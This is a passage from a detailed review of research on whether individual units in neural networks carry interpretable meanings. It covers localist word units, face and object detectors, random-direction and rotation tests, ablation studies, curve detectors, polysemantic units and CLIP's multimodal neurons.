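The ablations also tested only one word at a time, although the theory is that selective units let a network hold several words at once. The recordings have the same limitation. Martin points out that a unit that picks out words with an "n" when they come first in a list might respond to something else when they come third. The every-unit claim is about all contexts, so the 1,000-word test doesn't fully test it, even though it covers every possible word.

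### How far the result depends on the set-up

The artificial words probably made selective units easy to learn. Every "a" was identical, all words were equally likely, and the words had no meaning or grammar. Martin suggests that networks trained on real data, in which examples of the same category differ, might learn other solutions.

Local codes can also form when a network doesn't have to hold several things at once. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) trained networks without recurrence on one input at a time. Random patterns produced no selective units in any of 36 conditions. Photographs of faces produced them only when all ten pictures of a person shared one output. In that case, a network with 500 hidden units learned an average of six units selective for particular people. Vankov and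 Bowers say they have no good intuition about why. They also note that in all their work most hidden units were not selective, as the typical-unit claim predicts.

Martin, at Bowers's university, could not reproduce the 2014 result. His networks learned to hold lists of words without any units as selective as those in the original, and longer lists did not produce more of them. His networks failed to learn the hardest condition with the original settings, so he changed the training procedure and used different software, which means this was not an exact replication. He did find that networks with large initial weights, as in the 2014 study, have more selective units before any training.

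Large starting weights may therefore make the local solution easier to reach, but they are probably not the full explanation, because the original networks trained on single words from the larger vocabulary ended up with no letter units. Martin's failure is mainly evidence against the claim that networks must adopt local codes to avoid the superposition catastrophe. The weaker claim is that training can produce local codes when they help with a task. Some examples are enough to support it, and Bowers and colleagues had several such networks.

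## Object detectors in deep vision networks and the random-direction test, 2012–2024

From about 2012, much of the work on single units moved to networks that process photographs. Bowers and colleagues could test every hidden unit on every possible word, but these networks have thousands of hidden units, and nobody can list all possible photographs. The results therefore depend much more on which pictures the researchers use and how they score a unit's responses.

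### A face unit learned without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011, published at a conference in 2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They were partly inspired by research on grandmother cells in the brain. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct its input, without labels showing which frames contained faces. The training also rewarded sparse activity, which may have made selective units more likely.

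They measured selectivity on 37,000 test pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For each unit, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. They ran similar tests for human bodies and cat faces.

| Accuracy | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
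| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The second row is a useful control because the best of many units will always look somewhat selective. In another control, Le and colleagues removed the frames in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network. The best unit then reached only 72.5 per cent on faces, so the original unit's selectivity depended on faces in the training data.

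These units became well known as the face neuron and the cat neuron, but their scores are modest. An accuracy of 81.7 per cent means about 6,770 errors. Le and colleagues did not report precision and recall, but if half the errors were misses and half were false alarms, both would be 74 per cent. Precision also depends on how common faces are, and would fall to about 14 per cent in a collection with 3 per cent faces instead of 35.

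### Random directions that look just as meaningful

Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test pictures that activated the face unit most. Such displays were the usual evidence that a unit had a meaning, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that the displays were no evidence that units are special.

The activation of a single unit can be written as a weighted sum of its layer's activations, in which that unit has weight 1 and every other unit has weight 0. Szegedy and colleagues replaced these weights with random ones, which define a random direction in the space of activations, and looked for the pictures with the highest sums. These pictures seemed to have as much in common as the ones that most activated a single unit. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, for example, one random direction picked out digits with a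 loop at the lower left. They found the same in AlexNet, which had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units, that contains the semantic information".

If this is right, there is little point in reading single units, because nearly any direction would work as well. But the evidence consisted of looking at pictures. For the digits, Szegedy and colleagues showed the top pictures for four units and four random directions, with a short description of each row, and they did much the same for AlexNet. They did not score the rows or ask independent raters to compare them.

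Their descriptions were also loose. One random direction was sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and one of the units had a similar either-or description. A person who can choose the description after seeing ten similar digits will nearly always find one that fits.

The top pictures for a random direction would probably look alike even if individual units were special, for two reasons. A layer that gives similar pictures similar activations will tend to put similar pictures at the far end of any direction. A random direction also gives some units larger weights than others, so pictures that activate one of those units very strongly can rank at the top, and their common theme may come from that unit. Szegedy and colleagues conceded that their analysis covered only a particular subset of the inputs and did not explain the unit's behavior on the rest. The invented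 unit B at the start of this report illustrates this limitation, since it looked perfect on ten pictures but missed 190 dogs.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked people to label the units of two convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies each set of weights at every position in a picture, which produces a grid of activations called an activation map. Researchers treat the whole grid as one unit. Both networks had the AlexNet architecture. One had learned to name 1,000 kinds of object, and the other to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs.

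The scene network is the more interesting case because it was trained without object labels. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much as possible from pictures of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87 per cent of them. This suggested that the network recognized scenes by their objects.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" (2015) took the 60 pictures that activated each unit most, out of about 200,000, and cut out the regions responsible. Paid workers named what the regions had in common and marked those that did not fit. A unit's precision was the share that did fit. In each layer, about 60 per cent of the units had a precision above 75 per cent. Early layers responded mostly to colours and simple shapes, and later ones more to objects.

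The last convolutional layer of the scene network had 256 units, of which 141 detected objects. Fifteen of these detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a different type of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a set of labelled scenes (0.54).

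A count of 60 per cent is some evidence against the typical-unit claim. However, the 60 pictures are only the top 0.03 per cent of 200,000, and a unit could respond fairly strongly to thousands of others. Zhou and colleagues also asked the workers to look for a common theme. They didn't include any random directions for the workers to label, so the count doesn't address Szegedy's argument about random directions.

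### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judges with a fixed procedure.

1. Collect pictures in which people have labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The set, named Broden, covers 1,197 concepts.
2. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation map. Set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
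3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure the area that lies in both the marked and the labelled region, and divide it by the area that lies in either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. The areas are totals over all the pictures with labels of the relevant type.
5. Count the unit as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

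A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so 15 units that detect buildings would add only one to the total. Bau and colleagues call this count the number of unique detectors.

The IoU takes account of recall, which the workers' judgments did not. If P is precision and R is recall, both measured in pixels, then IoU = 1/(1/P + 1/R − 1). A perfect detector scores 1. The cut-off of 0.04 is very low, since a unit passes it with a precision and recall of only 8 per cent each, or with a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 4.2 per cent. The cut-off is presumably this low partly because the maps are coarse. AlexNet's last convolutional layer divides a picture into a grid of 13 by 13, which can't trace the outline of a lamp. Bau and colleagues say that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

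They also compared the automatic labels with human ones. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 were interpretable to human raters. For these units, raters accepted the procedure's label in 71 per cent of cases and a label written by a person in 91 per cent. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, mainly because Broden had too few labels for simple colours and textures. A unit with a clear meaning can therefore fail the test if Broden has no label for its concept.

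### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues could test Szegedy's claim because their score did not depend on anyone's visual judgment. If interpretable concepts lie in most directions, rotating a layer should change which concepts its units match but not how many. The number of matched concepts should fall if training aligns the concepts with the units' axes.

They multiplied the activations of the same AlexNet layer's 256 units by a random rotation matrix Q and scored the rotated units in the same way. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. When they rotated the layer in small steps from its original position to Q, the number fell as the rotation grew.

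The rotation does not affect what the network can compute. Multiplying the rotated activations by Qᵀ and then applying g, the part of the network after this layer, gives exactly the same output for every picture. This is the fur-and-wheels example in 256 dimensions on a trained network, and the original layer has five times as many unique detectors as the rotated one.

This is a good answer to Szegedy because it applies the same measurement to units and to random directions. The concepts come from a fixed list, so nobody can invent a description to fit the pictures. A direction also has to pick out the right part of the right pictures throughout the collection, which is a much harder test than having ten similar pictures at the top. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the study, also found units significantly more interpretable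 than expected of an arbitrary basis.

Szegedy was partly right, since a fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation. Some concepts appear in random directions, at least by the lenient standard of an IoU of 0.04. The experiment also compares units only with random directions, not with the best directions one could find. A direction that combines ten units might detect lamps better than any single unit does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with units but does not guarantee that they will.

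Bau and colleagues found that the number of detectors depended heavily on how they trained the network. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input had no colour. Widening the last layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors, but widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few new concepts. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

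### Does the network need its selective units?

Network Dissection measures what a unit responds to, but not whether the network uses that unit. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether networks use individual units by ablating them in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

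They gave each unit a selectivity index, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Batch normalization also made units less selective. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading and that such units might even harm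 performance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer network, trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene, and measured the damage to each class separately. Removing one AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

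The damage to the worst-affected of 365 classes will always be large, even when it has nothing to do with meaning. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by applying the random-direction test to ablation. They rotated the layer, set one rotated coordinate to zero, rotated the layer back and measured the damage. Removing a random direction hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did. Selectivity did predict a unit's importance when importance was measured by damage to the worst-affected class. A simple classifier could identify that class 38 per cent of the time from the unit's selectivity for the various classes.

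The two studies mostly agree on the facts. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. This is expected because a unit that responds to only one class is already near zero on most pictures, so setting it to zero changes little on those pictures, while removing a unit that responds to everything affects every picture.

Averaging is a less convincing explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, however. With only ten classes, a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by a noticeable 2.3 points. Zhou and colleagues did not test that network. They also measured class selectivity the same way as Morcos, who had warned that the results might not extend to units selective for features such as beds. The bed unit is such a unit, because "bed" was not one of the 365 classes.

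The bed unit also fits the joint-use claim, because it has a readable meaning but matters only for some scenes, and the network doesn't rely on it alone to recognize a bedroom. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most important units for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by over 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, others for a few, and some for none.

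In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues examined what individual units responded to and also manipulated them. In a network that classified scenes, they used the units to identify which visual concepts mattered for each kind of scene. In a network that generated pictures, they used the units to identify which objects the network allowed to appear together. Changing the units changed the output, which is better evidence that a network uses them than selectivity alone.

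### Training networks to avoid selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation was inconclusive because removing a unit shows only how it affects a network that has learned to rely on it, not whether the network had to learn such a unit. Spare copies of a unit can also hide the damage from removing it, as they may have done for some of Bowers's letter units.

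They therefore changed the training objective, which is usually to minimize the error on the labels. They subtracted from this error the units' average selectivity index multiplied by a number α. A positive α rewards selective units, and a negative α penalizes them. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

| Change in selectivity | Network and pictures | Effect on test accuracy |
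|---|---|---|
| Lower | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Rose by over 2% at best |
| 2.5 times lower | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | None |
| About 20 times lower | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Fell by about 2% |
| Higher | All the networks tested | Fell significantly |

Leavitt and Morcos found that training had suppressed selectivity in these networks, not just moved it from individual units to combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity, and even these were less selective than their counterparts in ordinary networks.

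This is strong evidence that a network can classify pictures well without units that respond to one class. Ordinary networks may still use the selective units they learn, and the bed unit is evidence that they do. The index also misses much of what makes a unit interpretable. A unit that responded equally to the five vehicle classes in a set of ten, and never to the other five, would score only 0.38, although "vehicle" describes it perfectly. Some of the networks with low selectivity could therefore still have had units with clear meanings. A network with a selectivity 20 times lower probably had few units as clear as that one, but nobody ran Network Dissection on these networks to check.

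### Does any unit deserve the name?

All of this work assumed that the units were detectors of something. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) questioned that assumption in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The colleagues included Bowers, whose word units Martin had tried and failed to reproduce. The team recorded 5,210 hidden units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and then scored the same units with several measures.

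- **Localist selectivity**, the standard in Bowers's earlier work, requires every picture of one class to activate the unit more than any other picture does.
- **Precision** is the share of the 60 most activating pictures that belong to one class, an approximation to the method of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues.
- **The selectivity index** is the one that Morcos used.
- **Informedness** is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at whatever threshold makes the difference largest. The hit rate is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other pictures that exceed the threshold.

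The measures disagreed widely. Precision and the selectivity index made units look much more selective than they were. The highest-scoring units missed most pictures of their class, responded to many pictures from other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues found no unit that was close to as selective as the letter and word units in Bowers's networks. They then checked units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and again found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

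A unit's selectivity index for a class can be high even when most of the pictures that activate the unit belong to other classes. In this test, AlexNet's 1,000 classes had an average of about 722 pictures each. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for every bus picture and for 5 per cent of the other pictures, and zero for the rest. Its average activation is 10 for buses and 0.5 for other pictures, so its index is 0.90. But that 5 per cent is about 36,000 pictures, so only about one in 50 of the pictures that activate the unit shows a bus. Precision on the top 60 pictures has the opposite fault, because even a perfect score accounts for only about 8 per cent of the bus pictures.

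Informedness does not fully solve this, since the hypothetical unit would score 0.95. One has to consider hits and false alarms separately, along with the number of pictures of each kind. Gale and colleagues, citing the 1995 study by Berkeley and Dawson, also drew jittered density plots, which make it easy to see how much the two groups overlap.

Their conclusion that these networks learn no object detectors is right if a detector must identify an object on its own with few mistakes. That is a demanding standard, and they tested AlexNet's units only against the 1,000 classes the network was trained to recognise. A good wheel detector would respond to buses, cars and bicycles, so it would score poorly as a bus detector. Smolensky would have expected units to represent features below the level of whole objects, so the failure to find a "bus" unit supports his view but does not show that the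 units have no meaning.

The result makes it harder to refute the every-unit claim with an object unit. The units in these networks were much more interpretable than random directions, but not reliable enough to have one meaning for every picture. The typical-unit claim depends more on the standard, since most units passed by the workers' judgments of the top 60 pictures but none passed by Bowers's standard.

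### Do different networks share the same axes?

All of these measures need a list of concepts or classes. Another way to test whether units are special is to compare two separately trained networks. If the axes were arbitrary, each network would end up with its own rotation, and a unit in one would have no particular counterpart in the other. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had looked for such counterparts in NETtalk and found none. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) developed methods for pairing units one to one across networks, and for matching small groups of units when no single unit matched.

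With hundreds of units to choose from, some pair will always look similar, so a good match alone does not show that two networks' axes have something in common. To test this, researchers again use a random rotation. They match the units of the two networks as closely as possible, rotate one network at random, and match them again. If the second match is worse, the original axes had something in common. Khosla and Williams, in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), introduced a measure for this purpose that can also compare layers of different sizes. In networks trained on small photographs, they found that the units matched better than chance and that the match got worse as they gradually rotated one network.

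In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, preprint 2024), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the comparison to brains. They found that the axes were consistent across people, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brain areas that handle the same sense. They also found that these axes had practical advantages over others, such as needing fewer active units. This is further evidence against Szegedy's claim, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of labels. But it doesn't show what the shared units mean, since two networks could share a unit that nobody can describe.

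The most likely cause is the activation function, which gives a layer its privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experiments in which activation functions directly caused representations to line up with particular axes, though not always those of single units. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the shared axes help. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding half for matching the units of a reference network and half for differing from them. In every layer they tried, the networks rewarded for matching were more accurate, with a larger difference in deeper layers. The advantage may not come from the axes alone, because the measure of matching also depends on what information the layer holds as a whole. A network rewarded for differing may therefore have lost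 useful information along with the axes.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tracked the same effect during the training of language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 29 points in training, the study compared two models of the same size, trained from different random weights, before and after a random rotation. Before training, the original axes matched better than the rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which is not distinguishable from zero. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and it continued until training ended. The architecture may well explain why some axes are better than others, but the models learned to use those axes during training.

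## Curve detectors and polysemantic units in vision models, 2017–2023

Network Dissection covered thousands of units but gave each little more than a label and a score. A team at OpenAI spent months studying ten units in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network of roughly seven thousand units trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes. The ten units respond to curved lines, and few hidden units in any large network have such thorough evidence for a single meaning.

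### Making a picture that drives a unit

Unlike training, feature visualization keeps a network's weights fixed and changes the picture. It starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel slightly to raise the activation of a chosen unit, makes all those changes, and repeats. In symbols, it searches for x* = arg max a(θ, x), where x is the picture, θ is the fixed weights, and a is the unit's activation. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this problem in 2009 as activation maximization, the term the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) also uses.

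Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that optimizing an image to activate a unit can separate what activates the unit from what only accompanies it. If a unit responds to photographs of dogs on lawns, the photographs alone may not show whether the dog or the grass matters. An optimized image contains only what raised the activation.

Without constraints, an image optimized to activate a unit is mostly noise, full of fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers suppress these patterns by penalizing fine detail, by requiring that the image still activate the unit after small shifts and rotations, or by searching only among images that a second model, trained on photographs, can generate. Strong constraints produce realistic images but make it hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the constraint.

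A single optimized picture can also suggest the wrong label for a unit. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the picture showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

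The procedure works equally well for a direction, because it can maximize a weighted sum of activations instead of a single one. Adding a unit for "black and white" to a unit for mosaics produced black-and-white mosaics. Random directions also often looked interpretable, though less often than single units, which agrees with the rotation experiment in Network Dissection. Carter and others extended the idea in 2019 with the activation atlas, a map of a layer in which each tile is a picture made for a typical combination of activations. An atlas gives an overview of what a layer can represent, but its tiles show combinations of activations, so it is not evidence about single units.

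### Seven arguments for curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave seven arguments that certain units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) developed the first four arguments in detail. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did much of the manual work on one unit, 379.

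Every visualization of these units showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This makes it unlikely that unit 379 is a clock detector, although many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks. It is also evidence against some other kind of input exciting the unit about as much as curves do. But visualizations show only what activates a unit most strongly. A unit could respond most strongly to curves and still respond weakly, and far more often, to something unrelated.

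The second argument uses natural images from the unit's whole range of activation. Unit 379 was active for 11 per cent of the dataset, usually weakly. Nick Cammarata took an equal number of images from each level of activation, more than 800 in all, and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Images that activated the unit strongly reliably contained curves at the right angle. Weak activations tended to come from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative values, which ReLU sets to zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation.

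There is good evidence that the curve detector is precise when it activates strongly, but the evidence on its recall is much less reassuring. Strong activations are so rare that, after correcting for how common each activation level is, most images labelled as curves seem to activate the unit weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve.

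They instead weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as one of 5 that occurs once in ten. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The other 45 per cent comes from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. To check these, the team multiplied the activations in the previous layer by their weights to unit 379 and visualized the result, which showed faint curves in many of the images. They concluded that the unit sometimes detects curves that people miss. This may be right, but the reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses the network's own response to overrule the human label. A second person looking specifically for faint curves would have been a more independent check.

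Drawings avoid the labelling problem, because the person who draws a curve knows its angle and radius. The best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Cammarata and colleagues also used angles made of two straight lines to test whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. An angle produced a small response when one of its lines matched the slope of the unit's curve, and rounding off the corner increased it. The units are therefore tuned to curvature as well as slope, though no set of drawings can test every other shape. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

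For the fourth argument, the team rotated natural images that activated one of the ten units. As each image turned, that unit's activation fell gradually and the next unit's rose. A unit that responded to clocks or some other object would be unlikely to show this pattern. The ten units cover the circle of angles unevenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves at two different angles, help to fill them.

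### Reading and rewriting the weights

The remaining arguments concern the connections between units rather than their responses. Each curve detector receives most of its input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Each earlier unit connects to it through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position. When the two units have similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the curve detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the curve detector.

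Examining the weights covers inputs that no one thought to try, since a strong second cause of activation would probably need large weights from some other kind of unit. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a cause. They found many smaller weights whose role they could not explain, and enough of these acting together could have a large effect. The grids also combine two steps of the computation and leave out the ReLU between them. The explanation works only if the earlier units are line and curve detectors, which requires separate evidence.

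The sixth argument is that units in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals, with weights arranged as one would expect. This addresses Harding's second criterion, that the network must use the information. It also fits the joint-use claim, because a circle detector must combine curve detectors for many angles. Measuring how much the network's answers depend on the ten units would take an ablation, because the weights alone do not show this.

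In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand from their account of how the originals work rather than copying the learned values. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. The artificial units responded much like the natural ones to drawn curves over a range of angles and radii, but unlike the originals, they could not cope with changes in colour and texture. An explanation that was too vague, or wrong about the main steps, would probably not have produced a working detector. The match shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the main behaviour, though the difference in handling colour and texture shows that the original units do at least somewhat more.

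Together, these arguments nearly refute the every-unit claim. They fall short only because, as Olah and colleagues concede, some rare second kind of input might still activate a curve detector. The units are less of a problem for Smolensky, since a curve at a particular angle is a much finer feature than "dog" or "bicycle".

This is also weak evidence against the typical-unit claim. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors because curves are easy to draw and the detectors lie only a few layers from the input, which makes these ten units unusually favourable cases. Olah and colleagues said that thousands of hours of studying units had convinced them that understandable ones are typical, but they added "or in some cases, other directions". The typical-unit claim predicts units that make sense only as part of a direction.

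Some units had a simple description that nobody had thought of in advance. One family in InceptionV1 responds when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Unit 406 in layer mixed4a looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues think "tilted circle" is a better label, but they consider the choice partly a matter of judgement.

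### A unit for cats and cars

Other units did not fit any such redescription. Unit 55 in a later layer, mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert presented it in 2017 as an example of a "strange mixture of ideas", and took units like it as a sign that single units may not be the right things to interpret. Olah and colleagues later called it polysemantic.

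Visualizing the unit produced optimized pictures containing whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The pictures showed no sign of a feature common to cats and cars, such as a pair of round, shiny shapes.

A polysemantic unit differs from a unit that responds to one thing in several forms. InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which suppress each other, and a later unit that responds to both. The label "dog head" covers everything that later unit responds to, even though the inputs look different. The only label that fits unit 55 is a list, "cat or car", which does not correspond to anything the network has to output.

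Polysemantic units also make connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The curve detectors were easy to trace partly because the units at both ends of each connection had a single meaning.

The network also mixes meanings that it had already separated, so a concept can have its own unit in one layer and be spread over many units in the next. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects cars from windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no unit as specific to cars, and the car information goes to several units that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer units, since dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place and later layers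 can separate the two signals.

*Zoom In* did not count how many units are polysemantic. The best early figure comes from a different network.

### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and San Francisco

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) sampled 50 units from the last convolutional layer of the part that processes pictures. They judged each unit using visualizations, the images that activated it most, and pictures of English words. They found 76 per cent interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the other 6 per cent. With only 50 units, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 76 per cent figure is 64 to 88 per cent.

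This direct count is evidence against the typical-unit claim, at least for this layer. However, the team made the judgements themselves, and most of the material came from the top of each unit's activation range. They also did not report a comparison with random directions, the comparison that made Network Dissection's count convincing.

Some of the units respond to a person or character in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it to a human neuron that had responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A unit for human faces in InceptionV1 hardly responds to drawn faces or text.

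The unit that Goh and colleagues studied most closely responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a unit in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images by hand. Of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 per cent were related to him. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less. Goh and colleagues therefore describe the unit as responding to a range of associated subjects, and most strongly to Trump. Other units also respond to associated subjects. A unit for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama, and a unit for mornings also responds to breakfast.

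These units are harder than curve detectors to reconcile with Smolensky's view, because people consciously use concepts such as "Donald Trump" and "Spider-Man" when they write a caption. But his view can still be partly defended, because the units' responses are graded. Goh and colleagues hesitate to call them concept cells and describe them as something like topics. The units would almost certainly fail Bowers's strict standard, which requires every image of one class to activate a unit more strongly than any image outside that class.

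CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of units rather than a dedicated unit for each person. The Trump unit, for example, contributes to the pattern for Pence. A unit can therefore be close to a local code for one person and part of a distributed code for another, which supports Plaut and McClelland's point that a code is local only relative to some set of things.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the results, CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but the team could not find a San Francisco unit or a simple combination of units such as "California" plus "city". Even a long list of a layer's readable units can therefore omit much of what the layer represents.

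CLIP's response to text is also evidence that the network uses a unit's activation and that the activation can be wrong. One unit responds to money, including piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI's researchers added such strings to a photograph of a dog, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. In Harding's terms, the unit's activation misrepresents the picture, because it leads the later stages to treat a dog as a piggy bank. The experiment doesn't isolate that unit, though, because the added text also changes the activations of other units.

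### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

If people can understand what a unit means, they should be able to predict its response to a new picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference pictures for a unit, either photographs or visualizations, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

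| Participants | Reference pictures | Correct with photographs | Correct with visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 92% | 82% |
| 23 | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 91% | 72% |
| 23 | 1 strongly activating | 73% | 64% |

Without reference pictures, people performed close to chance. Visualizations therefore helped, but ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. These results weaken the case for using visualizations to learn how a unit behaves on natural images. Visualizations may still be better at separating what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation, which the task did not measure.

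Experts did no better than lay people, and units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had selected as especially interpretable were not significantly easier to interpret than units chosen at random.

The percentages overstate how much people understood, because guesses are right half the time. If participants knew the answer in a proportion k of trials and guessed in the rest, they would be correct in k + (1 − k)/2 of all trials. A score of 92 per cent would then mean they knew the answer in 84 per cent of trials, and a score of 82 per cent would mean they knew it in 64 per cent.

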